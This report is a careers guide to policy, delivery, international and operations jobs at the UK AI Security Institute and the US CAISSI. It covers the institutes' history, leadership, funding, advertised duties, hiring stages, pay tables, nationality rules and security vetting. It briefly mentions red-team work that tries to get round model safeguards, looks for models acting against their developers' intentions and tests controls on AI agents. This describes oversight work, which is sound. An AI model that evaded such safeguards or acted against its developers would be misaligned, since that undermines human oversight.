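# Policy, international and operations jobs at government AI safety institutes for people without a machine-learning background

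## The institutes and the jobs that need no machine-learning background

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises ministers and officials on their risks. It mainly studies frontier models, which only a handful of companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) can build. Staff look for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into a power company's network or a novice make a pathogen, and try to get round the safeguards meant to block such help. If the developer agrees, they do this before it releases the model, a practice called pre-deployment testing. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two institutes in November 2023.

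People who know machine learning run the tests, but someone also has to negotiate access to the models, because in the US developers provide them voluntarily. By June 2026 the US centre had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Institutes also need people to turn test results into advice a minister can use, deal with other governments, and manage budgets, contracts and security clearances. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its *Careers* page that it wants "policy analysts and operators" as well as researchers and engineers, and it promises its researchers enough operational support to concentrate on research.

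### The UK institute

AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November, arguing that responsible action on AI requires technical expertise in the heart of government. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, so adverts from 2024 and 2026 may give different names for the same employer.

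The institute's remit is broader than its newer name suggests. In a 2026 job advert, AISI lists cyber attacks on critical infrastructure and AI-enhanced chemical and biological threats, but also large-scale disruption of society and the possible loss of control over very capable systems. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its policy and operations staff are civil servants, with civil service nationality rules, grades and pensions.

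AISI's leadership has been changing. Jade Leung, who played a leading part in setting up the institute, held two full-time posts until the end of September 2026, as AISI's Chief Technology Officer and as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. She gave up both for personal reasons, became Vice-Chair and took an advisory post at the government's AI Taskforce (a different body from the 2023 taskforce), according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former Chief Scientist and Yarin Gal as its former Research Director. For policy staff, Leung's move probably matters most, because she personally connected the institute to the Prime Minister and the next adviser need not hold any post at AISI.

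AISI's funding is growing. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for it in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. The Treasury did not say how many years the money covers, so it should not be read as an annual budget. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its UK counterpart has, which would put AISI's annual budget at roughly $80 million.

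The October package also contains £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and £70 million for a centre that will look for cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Much of the work of setting these up will be delivery, the civil service term for planning a project, contracting for it and getting it finished. People more interested in AI risk than in AISI itself might also watch for jobs there.

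### The US centre and its three names

The US AI Safety Institute dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration announced it around the time of the Bletchley summit. It sat in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. (Both dates come from a wiki article, *US AI Safety Institute*.)

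That first change of name came with a new brief. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on frontier AI, and the president's AI Action Plan then gave it seventeen tasks. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page of December 2025 groups these under headings such as security research, national security evaluations, the state of global competition and voluntary standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the attention to security vulnerabilities and to the risks of domestic and foreign models. Its president, Brad Carson, added that lawmakers now had to make sure the centre had the resources and authority it needed.

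The second change was mostly to vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers federal letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. It defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

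CAISI accordingly became CAISSI, short for *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, as its NIST page is titled. The seventeen tasks remain, and NIST calls them "as important as ever" on its *Careers at CAISSI* page, which repeats most of the December 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI". Anyone looking for old job adverts or former staff will have to search under all three names.

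NIST expects CAISI to represent US interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, and help secure US dominance of international standards. Someone who takes an international job there hoping to build common rules between countries could end up arguing against such rules.

It is also unclear who runs CAISSI. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official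 attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the centre's findings will become less independent, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. A new recruit could not be sure who would set the centre's priorities in a year's time.

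The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why. On 24 November, after that report, NIST asked for public comment on a CAISSI draft, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("uplift" is how much more people can do with a model's help). The draft gives guidance on how to run evaluations, but Congress was asking about reports on how safely particular systems performed.

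### Where the line between technical and non-technical runs

AISI sorts its vacancies into technical and non-technical roles. Applicants for technical roles can expect technical interviews and take-home coding tests. For non-technical roles, AISI relies on interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. A non-technical role can therefore be defined as one that AISI fills without a test of coding or machine-learning research. The work can still involve technical material. Someone who briefs ministers on cyber evaluations, for example, will read about them most days.

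Some posts are hard to classify as technical or non-technical. In its 2026 advert for a Technical Programme Manager, AISI wanted a senior person to plan and coordinate large projects across many teams. The job is paid as a technical one. At the lowest level on offer, about half of the £85,000 package is a "technical talent allowance", AISI's supplement for specialists. AISI justified the pay by the need for in-depth expertise in "advanced AI architectures", but did not list that expertise among the essential criteria. Those include a record of running complex programmes and "strong technical fluency", enough to work credibly with engineers and researchers. Experience with machine learning is listed only as desirable. The advert mentions an interview but no coding test. DSIT applied civil service nationality rules and ruled out visa sponsorship, although AISI says it can usually sponsor visas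 for technical roles.

By the definition, this seems to be a non-technical role on a technical salary. An experienced programme manager from a software company or research laboratory could apply without having trained a model, but a generalist who has never worked with engineers would struggle to show the fluency the role requires.

The 2025 advert for AISI's *Technical Engagement Lead*, by contrast, shows that a job advertised without a coding test can still be out of reach for most people without a machine-learning background. The work sounds like policy communication: planning what to tell senior government decision makers about advanced AI, and preparing briefings and demonstrations for them. Again AISI paid on the technical scale and mentioned no coding test. But it required a track record in relevant research and strong knowledge of frontier AI, including its supply chain and where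 its capabilities are heading. A degree in AI or machine learning was only desirable, and AISI listed AI governance among the relevant areas of expertise. So an established governance researcher who couldn't code might have got the job, but a good communicator from another field almost certainly would not have.

American job categories cause a different confusion, because federal agencies recruit into formal occupations. In February 2026 CAISI advertised for a manager of its relations with frontier developers and classed the post as social science. NIST's *Industry Partnerships Manager* (2026) advert, with a salary of $169,279 to $197,200, required a degree in behavioural or social science, or equivalent knowledge from education and experience. It also required a year of senior experience in managing major programmes, negotiating formal partnerships and overseeing the drafting of legal documents.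 Applicants had to have served as a "technical authority" in reaching consensus on controversial matters, a phrase that could put people off. In context it seems to mean having standing among technical people, since NIST asked for no coding or machine-learning research. The duties included running public comment campaigns on technical documents, like the one NIST began in November on the draft on uplift.

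A job classed as social science can still require a machine-learning background. NIST has used the same occupation for an AI Standards Coordinator, a post in its Software and Systems Division and outside CAISSI. Social scientists could apply, and the work is again largely negotiation, in the bodies that write technical standards. But even on the social science track, NIST required experience of technical research or development "to study or implement AI/ML tools". The two NIST adverts therefore have identical degree requirements, but only one is open to people without a technical AI background. The paragraph on specialised experience (in a British advert, the essential criteria) is a much better guide than the job title.

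### Who is hiring in late 2026

At CAISSI, nobody, going by the careers page that NIST last updated on 30 September. It lists six teams and marks each of them as not hiring:

- Agent Security, which tests how well AI systems resist attacks such as hijacking.
- Applied Systems, which measures how AI performs in real workplaces.
- Chem/Bio and Cyber, which evaluate dangerous capabilities in those fields.
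- Frontier Assessment, which works with developers on pre-deployment tests and writes briefings and memos for the rest of government.
- Partnerships, which manages agreements with developers and universities, writes guidelines and works on voluntary standards.

Partnerships, which placed the February advert, is the obvious team for someone without a machine-learning background. Frontier Assessment also has writing work, but NIST describes the people who stand out at the centre as engineers, scientists, security experts and measurement specialists. Its December 2025 invitation for expressions of interest did add "other talent with a passion for AI". CAISI employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, though NIST says some forms of engagement may have other arrangements.

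AISI had little to offer either in late November 2026. Its careers page showed no open technical roles and one vacancy, for a Workplace Technology Engineer in London. That post is in the Talent and Operations directorate, so it counts as operations on AISI's organisation chart, but it belongs to what AISI calls the "technical arm" of Business Operations and would hardly suit a policy generalist.

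The short list of jobs on AISI's careers page is fairly weak evidence that there is no other way in. AISI's adverts also appear on general job boards, as the two discussed above did. In the Technical Programme Manager advert, DSIT said it would keep successful candidates on a reserve list for 12 months and might offer them later vacancies. It also said existing civil servants could join on loan. The £120 million may produce more posts in 2027, but it is unclear how many will be for people other than researchers.

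The European Union has an AI Office, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia have institutes or comparable bodies. Their vacancies for policy, international and operations staff have not been checked for this report, and readers can't infer their hiring practices from those in London or Washington. Citizenship and language requirements are the first things to look up on their recruitment pages.

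## What policy, delivery, international and operations staff do

AISI advertised a good many of these jobs earlier in 2026 and described the duties in some detail. An advert shows what a manager wanted done, which can differ from what the recruit ends up doing, and few staff have written publicly about the work. With that caution, the jobs fall into four kinds, according to what people produce and who uses it:

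- Policy staff write advice for ministers and senior officials, who use it to take decisions and answer questions in Parliament.
- Delivery staff get projects finished for a research team, such as a model test, a contract with a supplier or a published paper.
- International staff work out agreements, shared guidance and joint projects with other governments and their institutes.
- Operations staff look after money, recruitment and internal systems for their own colleagues and for the researchers AISI funds.

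AISI's job titles don't follow this division. People with the title "Strategy & Delivery" mostly do delivery, while the Strategy team mostly does policy.

### Delivery: one pre-deployment test

AISI's *AI Model Evaluations* advert is for a Strategy & Delivery Lead who runs tests of frontier developers' new models. The lead reports to a Grade 7 programme manager and may manage one official junior to them. Many of the tests take place before release, when AISI thinks its findings can influence developers most.

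A test starts with AISI and the developer agreeing on what AISI will examine and when. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so the developer has to consent (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI doesn't say how much of this the lead negotiates, but more senior people probably secure the access and leave the details to the lead. The lead has to keep the test to a timetable that AISI calls tight and "sometimes ambiguous", and presumably has to replan if the developer moves its launch date.

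Once the test is under way, the lead coordinates between the company and AISI's research teams. If the cyber and biology researchers both need the model in the same week, for example, the lead has to find out how much access the company can give, tell both teams, and chase whichever one is running late. AISI also expects the testing team to bring in senior and technical staff from across central government departments.

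The lead then has to get the report agreed by senior civil servants in several departments and by ministers. AISI doesn't explain what "agreed" covers. Ministers might be able to ask for changes to the findings, or they might only approve how the government uses them, and the difference matters a good deal for how independent the tests are. The lead depends on company staff, researchers and ministers but isn't in charge of any of them, which is probably why this is a full-time job rather than something a researcher does on the side.

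Between tests, the lead works to improve the testing process, takes on wider research questions, and builds relationships with the national security agencies. AISI also expects the lead to help with hiring and away-days.

### Delivery inside the research teams

Other delivery staff work for a single research team, such as AISI's Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The Red Team has three sub-teams: Misuse tries to get round safeguards against harmful requests, Alignment looks for models that act against their developers' intentions, and Control tests the measures meant to stop AI agents doing damage. In its *Delivery Advisor, Red Team* advert, which closed on 9 August 2026, AISI sought one person to take over several kinds of work from the researchers.

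Contracts are a large part of the adviser's job. The adviser agrees with the sub-team leads what to buy from outside, finds suppliers, negotiates with them and checks that the results are worth the money and the researchers' time. Other parts of AISI, other departments, national security bodies and foreign partners also ask for the team's help or findings. The adviser decides which requests to take on, prepares the briefing and sometimes presents it. One of AISI's sample projects is a presentation at No. 10, for which the adviser would shape the content with researchers, build the slides and organise the visit.

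When the team wants to publish, the adviser schedules reviews, makes sure the figures are ready, and gets permission from senior staff and the communications team. The adviser would also build a hiring process for the team, which AISI expects to grow to more than 20 people.

AISI's Alignment team needs delivery staff for a different reason, which is that it pays for a lot of research by other people. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that humans intend. The team does some of this research itself and funds more through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Strategy & Operations Manager* advert sets out some very ambitious aims for the team:

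- Raise more than £100 million for alignment research from government, venture capital investors and philanthropists.
- Manage more than 100 research projects, which includes agreeing goals with the scientists and finding people to do the work.
- Repeat an invitation-only conference for 100 academics, making it bigger and better.
- Speed up grant-making, and advise the rest of government on alignment.

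The manager would own only two or three of these projects in the first year. According to AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* page, the Alignment Project's total funding was £27 million in February 2026, when the first 60 grants were announced. The fundraising target is almost four times that amount. The team had grown from 4 to 16 people in six months, so it had some experience of rapid growth, but the advert can't show whether anyone will raise the money.

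Delivery work can also be closer to data analysis. AISI's Core Technology team builds the software and computing systems that its researchers use, including Inspect, its open-source tool for running evaluations. The duties in AISI's *Strategy and Delivery Advisor* advert include combining data on usage and spending from several systems into a clear summary for senior staff. The adviser also tracks plans and risks, and sets up simple automation for repetitive work such as updating dashboards. Someone who dislikes working with spreadsheets would probably prefer the Red Team job.

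### Policy: advice to ministers and obstacles to research

AISI's *Strategy Lead* advert describes policy work most fully. The lead works in a team of nine drawn from the civil service, technology companies and strategy consulting, and is responsible for advice to ministers on AI security issues that cut across AISI's teams. The lead decides what AISI should recommend, wins ministers' support and explains technical findings and international developments in terms they can use. The lead also runs briefing for Parliament, where a minister may have to answer for AISI's work to people whose knowledge of the subject varies widely.

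The lead also deals with laws that hinder AISI's own research. AISI's two recent examples are reforms to the Computer Misuse Act and to testing for explicit material. The Act makes unauthorised access to computers a crime, which complicates research into how well AI systems can hack. Similarly, a researcher who checks whether a model will produce illegal images may commit an offence if it does.

A policy adviser would need to learn from the researchers what they want to do, find out which legal provision stops them, and work with the officials responsible for that law on a change that ministers will accept. This is one of the clearest cases where staff who don't run experiments could determine whether one goes ahead. AISI doesn't say what reforms it sought or how far it got.

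The Strategy team also serves AISI's own leaders. According to AISI's *Strategy Associate* advert, the associate takes a contested question, breaks it into parts, gathers evidence (including what comparable organisations do), brings a recommendation to the executive committee and follows it through to a decision. The associate also writes briefings and submissions for ministers. A submission is a paper that asks a minister to decide something.

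AISI warned applicants for that post that the government was reorganising departments and that jobs advertised under DSIT would move to a new department. Such a move would affect policy staff more than most, since it could change which ministers they advise.

A third policy job involves persuading the rest of government to take advances in AI seriously. AISI advertised for a *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* to find out what much more capable AI would mean for departments covering areas such as health, defence and education, and to plan how AISI should approach their ministers. The officer turns research into slides, briefings and demonstrations, and prepares AISI's director and other leaders for meetings, so much of this work reaches ministers through other people.

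### Operations: grants, money, people and systems

AISI's operations team has three parts, according to its *Operations Associate* advert. Business Operations deals with government procedures and internal systems, Finance manages the budget, and Grants runs funding schemes from start to finish. The associate supports Finance and Grants, mainly by processing claims from grant holders within agreed time limits. AISI also suggests projects such as automating the monthly spending report for senior leaders or writing better guidance for users.

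According to the job advert, AISI's *Grants Manager* designs a grant scheme, runs applications, awards the money and manages the funded work. By the time of the advert, AISI had run three schemes (Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project), which together enabled more than £34 million of research funding in 2025.

In the Alignment Project, delivery and operations staff do different work on the same grant. Going by the adverts, the Alignment team's manager would raise the money and agree with a scientist what the research should achieve. The Grants team would run the application process and make the award, and the Operations Associate would process the scientist's claims for payment. The boundaries are probably less neat in practice, because AISI lists improving grant-making among both teams' duties.

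AISI puts recruitment in its Talent and Operations directorate. In May 2026 the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* listed a "People and Data Lead" post at AISI, but gave only the title. AISI also asked the Red Team's delivery adviser to build a hiring process for that team, so research teams evidently do some of their own recruitment. Workplace systems belong more clearly to operations. The Operations Associate would help introduce and improve digital tools, and the Workplace Technology team in Business Operations does the more technical work.

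### International: the network, joint tests and briefings

There is much less evidence about international work than about delivery. The Strategy Associate would work with AISI's "experts in international policy", so AISI has staff who do this work, but none of the AISI adverts above is for such a post. The best description of the work comes from AISI's parent department.

DSIT's *International AI Senior Policy Advisor* advert is for a post in the department's AI International Team, which covers all of DSIT's AI priorities, including AISI. The adviser leads relations with the United States and Canada on AI, prepares ministers and senior officials for meetings, and represents the UK in the technology discussions of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. The G7 work includes negotiating texts line by line, which requires knowing what British policy teams want, what other countries will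 accept, and where a small change of wording would resolve a disagreement.

It isn't clear how sharply the government separates this team from AISI. An OECD profile, *Oliver Jones*, lists Jones as Deputy Director for International AI Policy at AISI in its heading, but as a DSIT deputy director in its text. People looking for international work on AI safety may therefore find relevant jobs at DSIT as well as AISI.

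The institutes' main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

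The network's main product so far is guidance on how to test AI. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed points that members agreed on, including that evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. Members had not agreed how flexible a standard report template should be, or how much evaluators should publish when the details could help someone misuse a model. The UK committed to leading the drafting of fuller guidance.

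The network had its first guide by the time it met in Seoul in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes also divided up some of the open questions. Canada's institute wrote about what evaluators should disclose, France's about what to prioritise when money and time are short, and Singapore's about testing whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them.

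Researchers have to supply most of the content of such guidance, but someone also has to organise the meetings, circulate drafts and find wording that ten members can accept. None of that requires machine-learning research. AISI doesn't say who does it. The closest documented work is the G7 negotiation in the DSIT post. National interests also play a part in the network. CAISI (2026), which hosted the San Diego meeting, said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions.

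Joint testing involves fewer countries and can move faster. AISI and its US counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and by the end of that year they had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July (CAISI, 2026). The two institutes tested the model together and published preliminary findings on its hacking abilities about a week after the release.

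Researchers ran that evaluation, but two governments also had to agree on a text within days. Non-technical staff probably did much the same work as the model-testing lead, but had to satisfy a second set of officials. This is an inference, since AISI's testing advert doesn't mention foreign institutes.

Officials have to negotiate the formal agreements that longer-term cooperation needs, and then put them into practice. In May 2026 AISI signed one with Australia's institute. The Australian Government says its terms include joint research, support for the network, and sharing information about new capabilities and risks. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the two institutes will also exchange staff. In June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security.

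The best evidence that AISI's own non-technical staff work with foreign governments is an advert for a delivery adviser on its Red Team. The team shares its findings with allied governments, and the adviser is the contact for requests from international partners. The adviser might work on a supplier's contract and prepare a briefing for another country's officials on the same day.

Some international work has also needed a lot of administration. In 2024, for example, AISI provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, which drew on experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN.

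### Mixed jobs and their limits

Some jobs are designed to combine several kinds of work. AISI's Societal Impacts team studies how AI systems influence what people believe and do, partly through large experiments with human participants. According to AISI's advert for the team's *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*, the delivery work includes getting ethical and legal approval for studies and keeping them on schedule. The adviser also arranges grants and contracts with outside researchers, which resembles operations work, and drafts policy reports and briefs officials on the findings.

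AISI is unusually frank about who would dislike these jobs. It warned Red Team applicants that the post might not suit people who want to do research themselves, lead or set strategy from day one, work only on strategy, or have a single, clearly defined remit. It also warned people who need to understand a subject from first principles before they act. That last warning seems especially useful for people from academia, where acting on a partial understanding is usually a fault.

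The Societal Impacts adviser is also barred from doing research but has some say in strategy, since AISI expects the adviser to help decide which risks the team should study. The limit on strategy can also loosen with seniority. The UK government's *Nate Burnikell* profile describes a career official who worked on the government's COVID-19 response and on housing Ukrainian refugees, and who later set AISI's research strategy and led its technical teams. He is now AISI's Chief Strategy Officer. One unusually senior career can't show how common this is, but it suggests that non-research staff need not stay in supporting jobs.

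### Accounts by former staff

There are few public accounts of what non-research staff do. The closest to one is an interview with Peter Wallich, formerly a senior AI risk adviser at AISI, in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, though he doesn't describe an ordinary week. Wallich and a colleague developed training on advanced AI that reached more than 400 civil servants. None of the adverts above lists training officials as a main duty, so this may be an example of staff shaping their own jobs, which AISI says it encourages delivery staff to do.

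In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former Chief Scientist, says some of his favourite experiences were meetings where experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service worked out how government should engage with AI. In his first days, colleagues asked him to check the technical details in the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Researchers and policy staff were contributing different things to the same text, which fits the adverts fairly well. Irving clearly loved the job and was encouraging others to apply, so his account is probably a little too positive.

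Irving thinks that friction with government has decreased in many ways because good results earned AISI more freedom. But Wallich says that rigid promotion structures in the UK public sector can frustrate staff, and that slow security clearances can keep experts out of classified discussions. Both could be right, since AISI may have won more freedom over its research while its policy and operations staff still depend on ordinary civil service rules for promotion.

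## How people without a machine-learning background get hired

AISI's non-technical jobs are a realistic way into AI safety for people with a few years' experience in another field, but hardly any would suit someone looking for a first job. "Entry" can mean either moving into AI safety from another field or starting a first job, so the word is a poor guide to whether a particular person should apply.

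### How much experience AISI wants

AISI is fairly flexible about AI knowledge when hiring. In January 2026 it advertised for its model-testing lead with the words "no prior AI experience required". The job was not for beginners, though, because the lead had to be able to run pieces of work independently and deal confidently with senior people.

Other delivery posts are similar. AISI said its Red Team adviser would "likely have a couple of years in a fast-paced environment", such as consulting or a start-up, which sounds more like a typical candidate than a strict minimum. For the Societal Impacts adviser, AISI welcomed "a range of experience levels", and the only essential requirement was a wish to reduce the risks of frontier AI. AISI didn't specify a number of years of experience for the Core Technology adviser either.

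The policy jobs are harder to get. AISI wanted its Strategy Associate to have worked in a strategy consultancy or an organisation's central strategy team, though knowledge of AI was only desirable. Its Strategy Lead needed experience advising ministers or senior officials and a deep understanding of Whitehall (the central government departments), which rules out nearly everyone who hasn't worked in government or very close to it. DSIT wanted its international adviser to have worked internationally, and across government on politically sensitive issues.

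AISI expected one policy hire, its Transformative AI Engagement Officer, to have a "deep understanding of AI technology", including how developers build the most advanced systems. The salary started at £40,415, less than the Red Team adviser's, so lower pay doesn't mean that AISI will teach the subject from scratch.

The Operations Associate post is the closest to an entry-level job. AISI accepted personal or academic projects as evidence that applicants were organised, and listed experience in a start-up, government or research only as desirable. Applicants still had to describe operational work they had done. A graduate who had run a student conference could probably do that, though people with paid experience could also apply. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board listed the post as a way to build skills and test whether the career suits you, which seems fair. But it is only one post,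 and applications closed in May.

AISI's August 2026 advert for a senior job, *Head of Business Operations AISI*, lists "strong AI Safety motivation" as essential but an understanding of AI policy, technology or risks as only desirable.

### From application to final interview

Applicants start with a CV and a written statement. The statement can be 250 to 750 words long, and some teams set questions instead. AISI asked Red Team applicants why they wanted to join that team, what they were proudest of having built or owned from start to finish, and when they had been most effective in a job. It asked applicants for the Alignment team manager job to remove their name and gender from their CV but leave in employers and job titles.

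The rules on using AI to write applications vary. DSIT generally allows it if the examples are true and come from the applicant's own experience. But for the Core Technology post, AISI asked applicants not to use AI for the statement and said they would have plenty of chances later to show how they use it.

The sift, the civil service term for the first cut, comes next. If a lot of people apply, AISI usually sifts on the CV alone. But AISI said it might look only at the personal statement for the model-testing lead, and DSIT said the same about its international adviser. The CV and the statement therefore each have to make the case on their own. An applicant who lists job titles on the CV and explains them only in the statement could be rejected before anyone reads the explanation.

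Many campaigns then have a screening call of about 20 minutes on the candidate's interest and experience. Others go straight to a longer interview on the same subjects.

The most demanding stage combines a task with questions about "behaviours", which are ways of working from a standard civil service list. AISI names the relevant ones in each advert, and "Delivering at Pace" and "Communicating and Influencing" come up most often. For the model-testing lead role, this stage lasts about 90 minutes and includes a scenario that candidates receive beforehand.

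The Strategy Lead task is the clearest example of what AISI tests instead of coding. AISI sends candidates a short scenario and asks for a ministerial briefing of at most two pages on a topical AI issue. It encourages them to use AI, and at the interview they explain their judgements, which model they used, and what prompts they gave it. AISI wants to know whether they can explain technical details to a non-expert, put the issue in its political and security context, and give advice that a senior person can act on. A candidate who submitted a model's draft unchanged would probably have trouble defending it.

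The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives inconsistent advice on how to answer the behaviour questions. According to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, non-technical candidates don't have to use STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result, a common formula for describing past work) or any other rigid format. But AISI told Strategy Lead candidates to prepare examples using STAR. Candidates can follow both pieces of advice by using STAR to prepare and then talking normally. Anyone whose advert mentions STAR should have such examples ready.

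Last, candidates meet senior leaders. For the Strategy Lead role, this is a 30 to 45 minute "fireside chat" about how the candidate would approach the job, and the candidate can also ask questions. AISI calls the chat informal, but it is part of the selection process and worth preparing for. AISI gives feedback only to people who reach an interview or assessment, and its adverts contain no figures on how many people apply or succeed.

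### Pay

AISI rarely names the grade in its adverts, but you can sometimes infer it from the reporting lines. The model-testing lead, for example, reports to a Grade 7 and may manage an HEO, so the post must be SEO. DSIT's *Head of Delivery* advert, for an AISI post in late 2025, does list the grade, as Grade 6, with a salary of about £79,000.

| Grade | Post | Advert date | Salary band |
|---|---|---|---|
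| HEO (probably) | Operations Associate | May 2026 | £36,735 to £43,020 |
| SEO | Model-testing lead | January 2026 | £44,195 to £48,620 |
| SEO (probably) | Red Team adviser, London | August 2026 | £47,355 to £52,090 |
| Grade 7 | DSIT international adviser | May 2026 | £54,415 to £64,995 |
| Grade 6 | Head of Business Operations | August 2026 | £69,675 to £82,860 |

DSIT expects new entrants to start at the bottom of the band, so the upper figure is mostly irrelevant to someone from outside the civil service. Pay also varies by location. AISI offered the Red Team adviser £44,620 to £49,065 in Manchester, with two trips a week to London at AISI's expense.

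The salary bands rose during 2026. AISI's first *Head of Business Operations* advert, in March, listed a salary starting at £67,250. By August the same job started at £69,675, 3.6% more.

DSIT contributes 28.97% of salary to a defined benefit pension, which pays a retirement income based on salary and length of service. For the Strategy Associate on £47,355, this comes to £13,718 a year and brings the value of the package to £61,073, but the contribution can't be spent on current costs such as rent in London.

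Technical staff also receive the technical talent allowance, which AISI pays as part of their ordinary salary. The allowance can be about as large as the base salary, as it was for the Technical Programme Manager, so a non-technical colleague on the same base salary would be paid much less. AISI calculates its pension contribution on base salary, so the allowance presumably adds nothing to their pension, but this offsets only a small part of the difference in pay.

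All these figures come from DSIT, which the government is breaking up. Responsibility for AISI is moving to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Pay bands and other terms may change as a result, so the current advert is a more reliable guide for applicants than the table.

### Nationality, visas and vetting

For many applicants from abroad, nationality and visa rules matter more than experience. DSIT opens these jobs to UK and Irish citizens, and to Commonwealth citizens who have the right to work in the UK. Citizens of the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can apply if they have settled or pre-settled status, which the UK created for people living there before free movement with the EU ended. Some family members and Turkish nationals also qualify.

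In most of these campaigns, DSIT also said it could not sponsor visas. A Canadian without the right to work in the UK would therefore meet the nationality requirement but could not take the job unless they got a visa by another route. For technical roles, by contrast, AISI can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality.

It's unclear whether people from other countries who have indefinite leave to remain, the UK's permanent residence status, are eligible. AISI's careers page lists that status as enough to meet the nationality requirement, but in the job adverts DSIT accepts it only from people who were eligible for the EU settlement scheme by the end of 2020. An American with permanent residence may want to ask the recruitment team before applying.

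The Red Team advert is even more confusing about eligibility. AISI first listed the usual eligible groups, but further down it said it might be able to hire people of "any nationality or background" and encouraged those who didn't meet the standard requirements to apply. In another advert for the same post, AISI included only the restrictive list and ruled out visa sponsorship. The "any nationality or background" wording may be standard text from AISI's technical adverts, so applicants outside the listed groups shouldn't count on an exception without written confirmation.

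Everyone goes through vetting that includes a criminal record check and the government's baseline checks. AISI listed only these checks for the Operations Associate and the model-testing lead. The Strategy Associate, the Alignment team's manager and the Head of Business Operations also need a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC). The Strategy Lead, the Transformative AI Engagement Officer and DSIT's international adviser need the higher Security Check (SC).

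According to AISI, CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and Developed Vetting (DV), the highest level, usually requires at least ten. A British citizen who has spent the last five years in Brussels could therefore meet the nationality rules and still have trouble with vetting. The government is changing the clearance levels, so the level required for a post may change before someone starts.

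### Why AISI's special hiring powers are little help

AISI has permission to hire some people without the usual open competition. Civil service recruitment must by law normally be fair and open, but the Civil Service Commission, which regulates it, can allow exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how AISI got this permission.

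In 2024 AISI told the Commission that it was competing for researchers who expected to start work about a week after applying. DSIT argued that it had to build the team quickly, and that the jobs required highly specialised AI and technical skills that it couldn't find elsewhere in government. The Commission responded with "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without making a case for each one. The hires had to stay within agreed limits on the type of role and how AISI assessed candidates, including technical interviews. The Commission monitored the results and later expanded the scheme.

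Class approvals are unlikely to help someone applying for a policy or operations job much. The argument about speed might apply to these jobs, but the one about scarce technical skills clearly doesn't, since government already employs thousands of people who can write briefings and manage contracts. The Commission doesn't say that class approvals exclude non-technical jobs, but AISI filled the posts above through ordinary competitions, and applicants should expect to go through one.

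### What career advisers recommend

The most detailed advice is in *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. The guide is for managers and operations staff across the AI safety field, mostly at small organisations, so not all of it applies to the civil service.

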